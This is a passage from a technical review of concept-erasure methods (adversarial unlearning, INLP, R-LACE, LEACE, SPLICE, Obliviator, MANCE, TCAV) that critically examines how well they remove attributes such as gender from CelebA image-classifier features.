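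The table gives the results for Male and Smiling. The attacker is a fresh ResNet-18 trained on the features.

| Network | Attacker's accuracy on Male, ordinary → unlearned | Smiling accuracy, ordinary → unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.9% → 51.4% | 79.0% → 78.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 60.1% → 50.4% | 80.3% → 79.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.7% → 50.8% | 81.2% → 81.0% |

On ResNet-50, the attacker's accuracy fell almost to chance (50%), while the Smiling classifier's accuracy barely dropped. Guo and colleagues got similar results when they removed Mustache or Big Nose from the ResNet-18, where the attacker's accuracy was 52.4% and 52.7%, respectively.

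Guo and colleagues probably balanced the attack data, judging by the Mustache result. Almost everyone with the Mustache label also has the Male label, so at most about 42% of CelebA's images can have it. Without balancing, an attacker that always answered "no mustache" would be right at least 58% of the time, and a trained predictor normally learns to do at least that well. If the data was balanced, guessing would score 50% for Male too.

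Even with that baseline, there is good reason to doubt that the attacker measured how much gender information the features contained. Gender is one of the easiest attributes to recognise in CelebA, and Liu and colleagues' classifier identified it with 98% accuracy. Guo and colleagues show that a decoder could largely reconstruct the photographs from the features before unlearning, so a good predictor should be able to identify gender from those features far more than 66% of the time. An attacker that missed so much before unlearning may also have missed a good deal afterwards.

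The Smiling accuracies are also low. Liu and colleagues reached 92%, and Aylapuram and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 94.2%, so Guo and colleagues' networks seem to have been poorly trained even without unlearning. A network that misses many smiles can lose information without losing accuracy, so the drop of 0.2 points probably understates how much accuracy a good classifier would lose.

The Smiling output allows a rough check on the attacker. By the earlier estimate, about 56% of women and 42% of men in CelebA smile. A classifier that is right for 81% of each gender's smiling and non-smiling faces would predict "smiling" for about 54% of women and 45% of men. Guessing gender from that prediction alone gives a balanced accuracy of about 54%, but the attacker scored only 50.8%, even though it had the features from which the network computes the prediction. The network's mistakes may have evened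 out the two rates, or the attack data may have had equal numbers of smiling men and women. Otherwise, the attacker missed information that the output contains.

The published loss has a further problem. Guo and colleagues start from

L = α[−I(z; x) + γ · I(z; s)],

where s is information in the image that has nothing to do with the task, and α and γ are positive. Lowering L should keep information about the image and remove s. (Male doesn't quite fit this definition, because it is correlated with Smiling.) Since s is hard to measure, they minimise an upper bound instead:

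−λ₁ I(z; x) − λ₂ I(z; y) − λ₃ I(z; A), with λ₁ = α(1 − β), λ₂ = αβ and λ₃ = α(β − γ).

The paper requires β to be at least as large as γ, so λ₃ can't be negative. The last term then lowers the loss when the features reveal more about Male, although the purpose is to make them reveal less.

The other terms don't fix this. Suppose the encoder drops one bit of information about Male and nothing else. Both I(z; x) and I(z; A) fall by one bit, so the bound changes by λ₁ + λ₃ = α(1 − γ). Dropping the bit lowers the loss only if γ is greater than 1. But Guo and colleagues used λ₁ = 5 and λ₁ = 2.5 in their tests of different settings, and a positive λ₁ means that β is less than 1. Under their condition, γ must then also be less than 1, so the encoder would be penalised for forgetting Male. The method makes sense if the condition is reversed, so that γ is larger than β. The most likely explanation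 is a misprint, but if their program followed the printed formula, something else must have caused the attacker's accuracy to fall.

Guo and colleagues also combine the two accuracies into one score. Their published values match the harmonic mean of the Smiling accuracy and one minus the attacker's accuracy. This score keeps improving as the attacker's accuracy falls below 50%, even though reversing the attacker's predictions would then identify the Male label with more than 50% accuracy.

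### A probe can rely on the wrong features

The problems so far come from predictors that are too weak. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) identifies a different problem. A probe for gender may rely partly on features that encode something else, so a method guided by the probe can damage those features and leave the gender information in place.

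They prove this under assumptions that should favour the probe:

- Some features encode only the concept and the others encode only the main task.
- The concept features alone are enough for a linear probe to classify every example correctly.
- The encoder is frozen.
- The probe is a max-margin classifier, which chooses the boundary with the greatest distance to the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on such data if it trains for long enough.
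- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept features, the task features also separate the two groups.

A made-up example shows what goes wrong. Each face has a gender feature g, positive for men and negative for women, and a smile feature s, which is +1 for a smile and −1 otherwise. The two faces whose gender is hard to judge are a man who isn't smiling and a woman who is. A probe that uses only g has its boundary at g = 0, but the max-margin probe uses g − s.

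| Face | g | s | Distance to boundary, g only | Distance to boundary, g − s | What remains after removing g − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to judge, man, not smiling | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Hard to judge, woman, smiling | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Easy to judge, man, smiling | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Easy to judge, woman, not smiling | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 | −4 |

Both probes classify everyone correctly, but the second probe's boundary is farther from the nearest face, so training selects it. If a developer then removes the direction this probe uses, only the combination g + s remains in the features. Gender is still obvious for the two easy faces, and would be even if they swapped expressions. But the two hard faces now have the same value of g + s, so the features no longer show which one is smiling.

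Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial training when the developer trains a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder. Under similar assumptions, there is a layer that mixes in the concept and separates the task labels by a wider margin than a clean layer, while giving the adversary no better accuracy. With further conditions on the examples nearest the boundary, the combined loss is lower for the mixed layer. The developer can't tell from the adversary's accuracy which of the two layers training has produced.

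These theorems show that failure is possible, but not how large it will be when the encoder also trains. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on text without the theorems' restrictive assumptions. They measured reliance on a concept by accuracy on minority groups, the examples that go against the usual association between task and concept. Their score is zero if this accuracy matches that of a classifier that doesn't use the concept. If such a classifier is right on 90% of the minority examples and the tested classifier is right on 72%, the score is 0.2.

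Adversarial training reduced this score on a task about contradictory sentences, but left it well above zero. On two tasks with tweets, it made no significant difference. Kumar and colleagues also started with classifiers that did not use the concept, which a good removal method should leave alone. Adversarial training made such a classifier start to rely on the concept. Repeatedly finding a linear probe's direction and removing it, as in the example above, eventually destroyed the task features. On artificial sentences, the classifier ended up guessing. (Other linear methods calculate the edit directly from the features' averages and spread, without training a probe.)

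Elazar and Goldberg treat any leakage as a failure of removal, but Kumar and colleagues object that a feature may be present without being used. That objection doesn't apply to privacy, because it doesn't matter whether an attacker infers gender from features that encode it or from features correlated with it.

The choice of test data can show whether a probe detects the attribute itself or only a task label correlated with it. If the task label alone predicts the attribute with 80% accuracy, a probe should still score about 80% after a perfect removal that keeps the task intact. When the task and the attribute were correlated, Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the attacker on balanced data. Kumar and colleagues obtain a clean probe by using only examples with the same task label. In the Smiling case, a researcher could train the Male probe only on smiling faces, so that the smile gives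 no clue.

### Several attackers and a measured level of chance

Öztürk and colleagues use a much stricter test for TEMPER, their method for removing gender or ethnicity from the features of a frozen face recognition network. They did not use CelebA, but the test would apply to any encoder. TEMPER uses a linear map to compress the network's 512 features into fewer features. It trains the map against an auxiliary classifier to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, while keeping photographs of the same person about as similar as before.

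After training, Öztürk and colleagues freeze the map and train four kinds of attacker: a neural network with four hidden layers, logistic regression, a support vector classifier with a nonlinear kernel, and a nearest-neighbour method. They train the attackers on one collection of faces, test them on different people in another, and report the highest balanced accuracy that any attacker reaches.

Testing on new people is essential because a person's gender label is the same in every photograph, so an attacker can memorise people instead of learning to recognise gender. For one TEMPER model, the neural-network attacker classified 88.7% of the training photographs correctly but had a balanced accuracy of 51.7% on new people. CelebA is split by person, so attackers can be tested on new people there too.

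Even if the features contain nothing about gender, the best of several attackers will probably score slightly above 50% by luck. To measure this effect, Öztürk and colleagues shuffled the gender labels among people 1,000 times, giving all photographs of a person the same label. Each time, they recalculated the best score from the attackers' existing predictions. In 97.5% of the shuffles, this score stayed below a limit that ranged from 50.0% to 51.4%, depending on the model. A result above the limit is evidence that some gender information remains.

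The table shows TEMPER's results. The match rate is the share of same-person comparisons the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. PFRNet is an earlier removal method, shown at its strongest setting.

| Change to the features | Best attacker on gender | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Keep the 42 main directions of variation, ignoring gender | 70.7% | 92.0% |
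| TEMPER, 42 features, λ = 3 | 54.5% | 92.1% |
| TEMPER, 42 features, λ = 30 | 51.7% | 81.0% |
| PFRNet | about 50% | below 0.1% |

PFRNet hid gender by making everyone's features nearly identical, so the system could no longer recognise people. An attacker's score on the hidden attribute therefore means little without a measure of what other information the features retain.

The second row is a control because it involves no gender labels. Keeping fewer features alone removed much of the gender information, and keeping 22 accounted for more than 80% of TEMPER's reduction. Boedi and Grabner saw a similar effect when they trained a small network to ignore whether an image of a digit had inverted colours. A retrained output layer could detect the inversion 57% of the time from 20 features, but 85% of the time from 100. An adversarial method that also shrinks the feature layer should therefore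 be compared with shrinking alone.

Even the 51.7% in the table is above the limit from the shuffled labels, so this TEMPER model's features still contain a little information about gender. Only two of the gender models, both with 22 features, were at or below their limits. When Öztürk and colleagues trained new attackers on half of the people in the test collection and tested them on the other half, the 51.7% rose to 53.6%. For ethnicity, where guessing scores 25%, one model's leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. Leakage measured with the best of four attackers can therefore be well below what the best possible attacker would find.

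### How strong the probe should be

A successful attacker proves that the features contain information about the attribute. Öztürk and colleagues give a lower bound of H − C on this information, where H is the entropy of the labels and C is the attacker's average cross-entropy on new data. If the attacker does no better than guessing, the bound is zero or less, which doesn't show whether the attribute was removed. Failures by more attackers can strengthen the evidence for removal but can't prove it.

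Small choices in training an attacker can determine whether an attribute appears to have been removed. In an early version of TEMPER, the auxiliary classifier never exceeded 51.8% on gender, while a fresh neural network always reached at least 62.2%. At one setting, a neural network trained without rescaling its inputs or weighting the two genders equally predicted "male" for everyone. Its balanced accuracy of 50.0% would have suggested perfect removal, but with those two corrections the attacker reached 70.4% on the same features.

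Linear probes can miss much of the attribute information that a neural network recovers. On the original face recognition features, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of only 65.1% on gender, compared with 95.8% for the neural network. But logistic regression was the strongest probe on 14 of the 41 TEMPER models trained with the larger values of λ. A flexible predictor may overfit when little information is left, so it makes sense to run both kinds of probe.

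The right probe strength depends on what the developer needs to know. Testing privacy requires the strongest attackers the developer can train. A linear probe is better suited to testing whether a particular linear head could use the attribute, although it doesn't show that the head does use it.

In either case, the probe should first succeed on the original features, which Guo and colleagues' attacker did not.

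## Editing the features directly: linear and nonlinear erasure

Adversarial training changes the encoder. If the encoder is already finished, a developer can instead add a fixed calculation that edits its features before they reach the head. Some of these edits provably prevent linear predictors from recovering the erased attribute, at least on the images used to fit the edit. But on CelebA images, small neural networks have recovered several of the erased attributes.

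### Three linear methods

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats two steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the features z. Call its weight vector w.
2. Replace every z with z − w(w · z)/(w · w), which removes the component of z along w.

The rounds continue until a newly fitted linear classifier does no better than guessing.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) shows that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. Its method, R-LACE, treats the problem as a game between a linear predictor and a projection that deletes a chosen number of directions. R-LACE alternates between adjusting the predictor to lower its loss on the projected features and adjusting the projection to raise that loss. Exact projections are hard to search through, so R-LACE also allows blends of several projections during the search.

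LEACE needs no search, because *LEACE* gives the best edit as a formula. For a yes-or-no attribute, let μ be the average of all the features, Σ their covariance matrix, and d the difference between the average features of the two groups. The edit is

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ).

Reading from the right:

- z − μ centres the features.
- W is the inverse square root of Σ. It "whitens" the features, so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
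- P keeps only the part of the whitened features that lies along Wd, the whitened difference between the groups.
- W⁺ undoes the whitening.

LEACE then subtracts the result from z. If Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

The edit moves each face's features along d by an amount that depends on a linear score. This makes the two groups' averages equal, which is the condition for linear erasure. The edit changes the features less, in mean squared distance, than any other edit that equalizes the averages by multiplying the features by a matrix and adding a constant.

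A small example shows how the methods differ. Let a be +1 for a face with glasses and −1 otherwise, and let b be +2 for a bright photograph and −2 for a dark one, with brightness unrelated to glasses. The features are (a + b, b). A linear classifier can detect glasses perfectly by subtracting the second feature from the first.

| Face | Original | INLP, one round | R-LACE, ideal solution | LEACE |
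|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, bright | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Glasses, dark | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| No glasses, bright | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| No glasses, dark | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |

INLP removes the direction the classifier used, but the feature values are still higher on average for faces with glasses. Another round would remove the only remaining direction, along with the brightness information. R-LACE removes the direction in which the group averages differ, which is the whole first feature. LEACE calculates *a* from the two features and subtracts it from the first, so both features still contain brightness information. The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE, compared with 5 for R-LACE.

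Ravfogel and colleagues tested the two older methods, INLP and R-LACE, on short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model. Before any edit, a linear classifier recovered the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction lowered this to 52.5% with R-LACE, about the same as guessing, but only to 99.0% with INLP. INLP needed about 100 directions to reach 53.2%, which also lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%. With R-LACE, profession accuracy was still 78.9%.

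### Erasing attributes from pixels

Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE directly to CelebA photographs. They shrank each image to 50 by 50 greyscale pixels and used the 2,500 brightness values as features. For each of six attributes (glasses, smile, mustache, beard, bald and hat), removing one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of the majority class's share.

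In the edited images, the projection that erased glasses drew something like sunglasses on every face, and the one that erased smiles blurred the area around the mouth. The result for smiles is the most informative, because about half of CelebA's faces smile. For an attribute as rare as Bald, a classifier's accuracy might be within a percentage point of the majority share even without an edit.

In their paper on preserving task-relevant information, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters propose SPLICE, which is designed to remove one attribute while limiting damage to a second. Like LEACE, it makes the average features equal for images with and without the removed attribute. It also keeps the covariance between the features and the second attribute's label exactly the same. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it picks the one that changes the features least.

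One experiment applied SPLICE to the pixels of 10,000 CelebA images to remove Smiling while protecting Eyeglasses. The images were chosen so that 90% of the smiling people wore glasses and 90% of the others did not. When two attributes are this strongly correlated, removing Smiling can easily damage Eyeglasses as well. SPLICE instead tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without. The experiment was meant only to illustrate what each projection removes, and the evidence is a set of example images and averages of them.

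Neither pixel experiment reveals much about a trained network. A linear classifier on raw pixels is a weak detector because it gives each position in the image one fixed weight. A convolutional network can combine neighbouring pixels in nonlinear ways, so it may still detect a smile in an edited photograph. Training an encoder with a linear head favours last-layer features from which a linear predictor can read the attribute, so a linear edit might remove more from those features than from pixels. Ravfogel and colleagues chose pixels to make the edit visible and left deep image networks to future work.

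### What linear erasure leaves within groups

LEACE guarantees that the average features over all faces with the attribute equal those over all faces without it, but a linear predictor can still detect the attribute within a smaller group, such as people wearing lipstick.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable when two labels are correlated and the edit preserves any linear information about the other label. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a linear score averages m₁ for lipstick-wearers and m₀ for everyone else, and that within each of these groups men and women have the same average. If a share q₁ of the men and q₀ of the women wear lipstick, the overall averages for men and women differ by

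(q₁ − q₀)(m₁ − m₀).

In CelebA, q₁ is about 0.6% and q₀ about 80.5%, so the difference is −0.80 times (m₁ − m₀). Erasing Male linearly makes this difference zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and the score has the same average with and without lipstick. So if any linear score still separates lipstick-wearers from others on average after erasure, men and women with the same lipstick label must differ on that score.

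SPLICE is designed to preserve such a score. In the Smiling and Eyeglasses experiment, the corresponding difference in shares was 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the effects of the two labels on a score add up, a smile must lower the score by 80% as much as glasses raise it. Someone who knows whether a person wears glasses could then use the score to help predict whether that person is smiling.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA images with four general-purpose encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. In every encoder, the erased attribute remained detectable among people with the same label for the other attribute. The stronger the correlation between the two attributes, the more the results of the usual test on all images differed from those of a test within these groups.

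Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the averages equal within each group. This keeps more information about the other label, though on CelebA it mostly helped strongly correlated pairs. But someone can still infer the erased attribute from the other label. The lipstick label alone predicts Male with an AUROC of about 0.90 (one half plus half of 0.80). TC-LEACE therefore suits a developer who wants to share features for detecting lipstick and reveal no more about gender than lipstick itself does, but not one who wants to hide gender altogether.

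He and colleagues also point out that LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. The average features of new images will differ slightly between the groups, and an attacker with labels for some of the new images could train on that difference.

### Erasing against nonlinear predictors

To defeat nonlinear predictors, an edit has to make the whole distribution of the features the same in both groups. Earlier methods tried to do this by computing many nonlinear functions of the features, such as squares, and then erasing the attribute linearly from the enlarged set. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this stops predictors that are linear in the enlarged set, but a predictor that combines the new features nonlinearly can still recover the attribute.

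Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders that transform the features further. Each one minimises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of n faces, HSIC uses one table K of how similar each pair of faces is in its features, and another table L of how similar the pair is in the attribute. The estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

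where multiplying by H subtracts averages from the tables. It is large when faces with similar features tend to share the attribute. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, it is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent.

Constant features would also have an HSIC of zero, so the training loss rewards dependence on useful information: the original features, the current encoder's input and, if available, the main-task labels. After each encoder, a second step looks for functions of the new features that correlate with this information but not with the unwanted attribute, and the next encoder starts from those functions. Akbari and colleagues work in small rounds because they expect a single large optimisation to discard weak but useful information.

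In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) use a projection instead of a new encoder. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that makes the two groups' distributions as similar as possible. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. They tested the method on text.

### MANCE: small steps among natural features

Avitan and colleagues start from the idea that the features of real photographs occupy only a small, curved part of the feature space. An edit that moves a face's features outside that part may damage other attributes unnecessarily. Their method, MANCE, therefore restricts the direction and size of each change. It runs for 60 rounds, and in each round it edits every face as follows:

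1. Take a small neural network trained to predict the attribute from the current features, and compute the direction in which its prediction changes fastest for this face.
2. Find the unedited features nearest to this face's current features, and the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the prediction's direction that lies along these, giving more weight to directions with more variation. Scale the result to length one and call it u.
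4. Replace z with z − λ(z · u)u. The multiplier λ is as large as possible, up to 64, without moving the face by more than a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE trains a new predictor on the edited features every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can leave a subtler one that a new network can find.

The full version, MANCE++, begins with two linear edits. It applies LEACE to make the group averages equal, then removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most. In the earlier example of two groups with the same average but variances of 1 and 9, the second edit would remove the difference that a squared feature reveals.

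The CelebA experiment used features from CLIP's image encoder and erased each of the 40 attributes in turn, with 1,200 training images for each edit. A new neural network with one hidden layer then predicted the attribute on 300 test images. The leakage figures below are the network's accuracy minus the share of the majority class, in percentage points.

Avitan and colleagues measured damage by the average accuracy on five control attributes. They ran the experiment once with the five attributes least correlated with the target and once with the five most correlated. For Male, the most correlated are Wearing Lipstick, Heavy Makeup, No Beard, Attractive and 5 o'Clock Shadow. They set damage budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. For each method and attribute, they reported the round with leakage closest to zero among those within the budget. Coverage is the number of attributes for which a method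 had a round within the budget. A low average leakage means little if coverage is also low, because the average leaves out the attributes on which the method did too much damage.

The table shows leakage for selected attributes with a budget of 5 points. A dash means that no round stayed within the budget.

| Attribute | LEACE | MANCE++, least correlated controls | MANCE++, most correlated controls | Obliviator, least correlated controls | Obliviator, most correlated controls |
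|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick | 40.0 | −0.3 | 28.7 | −4.3 | – |
| Male | 37.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 0.0 | – |
| Smiling | 30.3 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | – |
| Heavy Makeup | 25.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Attractive | 15.3 | −0.3 | 15.3 | −12.0 | – |
| Young | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Eyeglasses | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LEACE did very little to stop the neural network from recognising gender. Assuming the test sample had the same share of men as CelebA's full test set, the network still classified nearly 99% of the images correctly. INLP did hardly better, leaving 36.3 points for Male and 22.3 for Smiling.

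MANCE++ and Obliviator both removed all measurable leakage for Male when the controls were weakly correlated. With strongly correlated controls and the same budget, MANCE++ left as much leakage as LEACE did, and Obliviator could not stay within the budget.

### Why Male did not fit the budget

The bound on correlated attributes explains most of the result for Male. If the features were independent of Male, no lipstick detector could be right on more than about 67% of CelebA's images. Even after LEACE had erased lipstick linearly, the neural network detected it with roughly 93% accuracy, 40 points above the majority share. Hiding Male completely would therefore lower lipstick accuracy by about 26 points. Averaged over the five controls, that is a loss of about 5.2 points even if the other four lose nothing, so no erasure method could have hidden Male completely and met the 5-point limit unless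 accuracy on another control rose.

The erasure that reached zero leakage with weakly correlated controls did the same damage, but the budget didn't count it. Those controls were Narrow Eyes, Blurry, Straight Hair, Receding Hairline and Pale Skin. A developer who looked only at them would conclude that erasing Male did almost no harm.

Averaging also hides uneven damage. A 5-point average loss allows one control to lose 25 points if the other four are unchanged.

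### Comparing MANCE++ and Obliviator

The next table compares the two methods with the most correlated controls. An attribute counts as "at chance" if its leakage is within half a point of zero.

| Damage budget | MANCE++, covered | MANCE++, at chance | Obliviator, covered | Obliviator, at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 points | 34 | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 points | 38 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
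| 10 points | 40 | 36 | 34 | 34 |

MANCE++ clearly outperforms Obliviator when the budget is tight, but the two methods are close at 5 or 10 points. Many of the successes required no nonlinear erasure, because 16 of the 40 attributes were already at chance after LEACE alone. On the other 24, MANCE++ reached chance for 4 attributes with a 1-point budget, 13 with a 3-point budget and 17 with a 5-point budget, while Obliviator did so for 0, 4 and 15.

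MANCE++'s leakage at the 5-point budget averaged only 2.5 points over 38 attributes, but almost all of it came from Male, Wearing Lipstick, Attractive and Heavy Makeup. The average is therefore of little use to a developer who wants to remove Male.

Avitan and colleagues credit MANCE++'s advantage to staying among natural features. To test this, they ran a version without that restriction, which brought only 17 attributes to chance with the most correlated controls and a 5-point budget. But that version also lacked the limit on how far a face can move, and it used a fixed multiplier of 29.31, the average from MANCE++'s runs on text. Such large multipliers are harmless in MANCE++ because they occur when the component being multiplied is tiny. Without the limit, the same multiplier can move a face much too far. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the steps' direction from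 that of their size.

### How much the zeros prove

With 300 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points. That is small compared with the 37 points of leakage that LEACE left for Male. But a result counts as "at chance" only if it is within one image of the score from always giving the majority answer, and a true leakage of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed in such a result.

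The way Avitan and colleagues selected their results makes this worse. They measured leakage on the test images after every round and reported the best round within the budget, so MANCE++ had up to 60 chances to get a low score partly by luck, while LEACE had one. Choosing the round on the validation images and measuring its leakage once on the test images would have avoided this.

For rare attributes, zero leakage may mean only that the probe predicted the same class for every image. At the 5-point budget, LEACE, MANCE++ and Obliviator all had zero leakage for Bald with either set of controls. But a sample of 300 images contains only about six bald people, and the 1,200 training images contain about 25. Comparing AUROC or balanced accuracy before and after the edit would be more informative.

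A score well below the majority share is not a sign of better removal either. After Obliviator's edit, the probe for Attractive scored 12.0 points below the majority share with the least correlated controls. If the sample was split about evenly on this attribute, reversing the probe's answers would identify the label about 60% of the time. The pattern the probe learned from the training images was apparently reversed in the test images, perhaps because the edit was fitted too closely to the training set.

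The probe was also weaker than it could have been. It had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, while the predictors that guided MANCE's edits had 512 units and trained for 800 steps. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed probe can measure erasure but cannot guarantee it. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a near-chance score can be badly misleading. When they trained BERT against a gender adversary, the adversary ended close to chance, but a newly trained classifier recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy. The test of MANCE does use a fresh probe, but a stronger test would use several kinds of attacker trained on far more than 1,200 images.

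Finally, CLIP learned from images and their captions, not from CelebA's labels. The experiment shows that a general-purpose encoder can retain much nonlinear information about a face after linear erasure. A network trained to predict the 40 attributes through a linear head may encode more of that information linearly, in which case LEACE would leave less behind. Repeating the experiment on such a network would show whether it does.

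### Passing edited features through the rest of a network

The CelebA edits described so far all changed pixels or an encoder's final features. A developer might instead edit a middle layer and let the later layers compute the outputs. If the edited features were fully independent of the attribute, the outputs would be too. Linear erasure doesn't guarantee this, because the later layers are nonlinear.

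A single ReLU can undo linear erasure. The feature in the earlier example has an average of zero in both groups and variances of 1 and 9. After a ReLU, its average is 0.40 in one group and 1.20 in the other, so a linear predictor can detect the attribute from the next layer's input.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Afterward, a linear classifier could only guess a word's gender association, but nonlinear classifiers still recovered it with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers recommend passing linearly erased features only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer.

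For deeper networks, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the edit at every layer in turn to remove linear information that the preceding layer has recreated. The paper used it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech. Between edits, a layer can still use nonlinear information about the attribute, so equal averages at every layer don't prove that the network has stopped using it.

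Obliviator can change the number of features, as Avitan and colleagues note, so the next layer may be unable to accept its output. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers because preserving one covariance exactly can distort the features badly. Later layers may then produce poor answers simply because the features are unlike any they received in training. A fall in accuracy after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the network was using the attribute, unless a random edit of the same size reduces accuracy less.

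The closest work to a test on a face classifier is *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023), which removed an unwanted attribute from a network's last-layer features and trained a new linear head on the result. A probe for one attribute may rely partly on features that encode another. To address this, the paper's method, JSE, fits linear predictors for the main task and the unwanted attribute together and requires their weight vectors to be at right angles. It then projects out the task direction and repeats the fit until no task information remains, so the direction it finds for the unwanted attribute should encode only that attribute.

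Holstege and colleagues report that JSE separated the two better than earlier methods on CelebA and two other datasets. However, the later SPLICE paper notes that methods of this kind give up the guarantee of linear erasure to keep more information about the task. JSE may therefore help a new head stop using an attribute that a probe can still find. The experiment doesn't show what several nonlinear layers would do with the features, because only a linear head follows the edit.

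*Inference Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more direct target for an edit, the classifier's own features for a matched image without the visual cue. Its method, Evidence Reset, learns from pairs of matched images, one with the cue and one without. For Eyeglasses, the edit would give a face with glasses the features that the same classifier computes for that face without them. If the edit succeeds, the later layers receive features that could have come from a real photograph, and the cue should no longer affect the decision. This tests whether the classifier uses the attribute, and an edit can pass even if some probes still detect the attribute.

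## Concept vectors: measuring and reducing a classifier's reliance on an attribute

A probe can show that Eyeglasses is recoverable from a network's features, but not whether the Smiling output depends on glasses. To test that, a researcher can find the direction in feature space that represents glasses, move the features slightly along it and see whether the output changes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this test, and other researchers later turned it into training methods that make a classifier less dependent on an attribute.

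### From a linear classifier to a sensitivity score

The method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images. Record the network's features for both sets at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weight vector, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector (CAV) v.
3. For each image of the class under study, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the features z, which gives the rate at which the output rises with each feature. The concept sensitivity is the dot product of this gradient with v.
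4. Count the images with a positive sensitivity. Their share is the TCAV score.

The concept images need not come from the network's training data, and 30 were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments. But any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. If the network does not use the concept, the sign of the estimated sensitivity should be random, and the average score should be close to 0.5.

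The method was tested on networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. How often the word matched the picture varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely tracked each network's accuracy on pictures without words, which measured how much the network relied on the picture itself. In an ordinary image classifier, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the output for "apron", although gender was not one of the network's labels.

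### High accuracy and zero sensitivity

Step 2 measures whether the attribute is decodable, and step 3 measures whether the output uses it. These results can differ widely even in a classifier with only two features, s and g. Let s be +1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, and let g be +1 for glasses and −1 otherwise, plus normally distributed noise. Half of the faces have glasses, independently of whether they smile. The CAV for glasses is (0, 1).

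| Noise in g (standard deviation) | Accuracy at detecting glasses | Smiling output | Sensitivity to glasses | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 95% | s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 95% | s + 0.01g | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | s + 2g | 2 | 1 |

If the Smiling output is s, where s represents the smile, it doesn't use glasses, even though the CAV's classifier detects them with 95% accuracy. If the output is instead s + 2g, where g represents glasses, it depends more on g than on s, although glasses are hard to detect in this case.

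The TCAV score also loses information because it uses only the sign of the sensitivity. It is 1 for both s + 0.01g and s + 2g, although their sensitivities differ by a factor of 200. The zero in the top row is misleading too, since an output that fell sharply with g would also score 0. In practice, a CAV estimated from a limited sample would point slightly off the g axis, and repeated estimates would give a mixture of zeros and ones.

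*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha et al., 2026) proves that a TCAV score, the share of images with positive sensitivity to a concept, can only be 0 or 1 when the head is linear, as it is after the last feature layer of most CelebA classifiers. The gradient is then the head's weight vector w for every image, so the sensitivity to a concept vector v is always w · v. It makes more sense to report w · v than the TCAV score.

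In earlier layers the gradient varies between images, so the score can be 0.5 even when the classifier's output depends strongly on the concept. If the sensitivity is +3 for half of the images and −3 for the other half, the score is the same as for a network that doesn't use the concept.

### Choosing the direction

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes two common ways to compute a CAV. The original TCAV software uses the weights of a linear support vector machine as the CAV. A simpler method subtracts the average features of images without the concept from the average features of images with it. The result, also called a pattern-CAV or signal-CAV, is the same direction d as in the LEACE formula.

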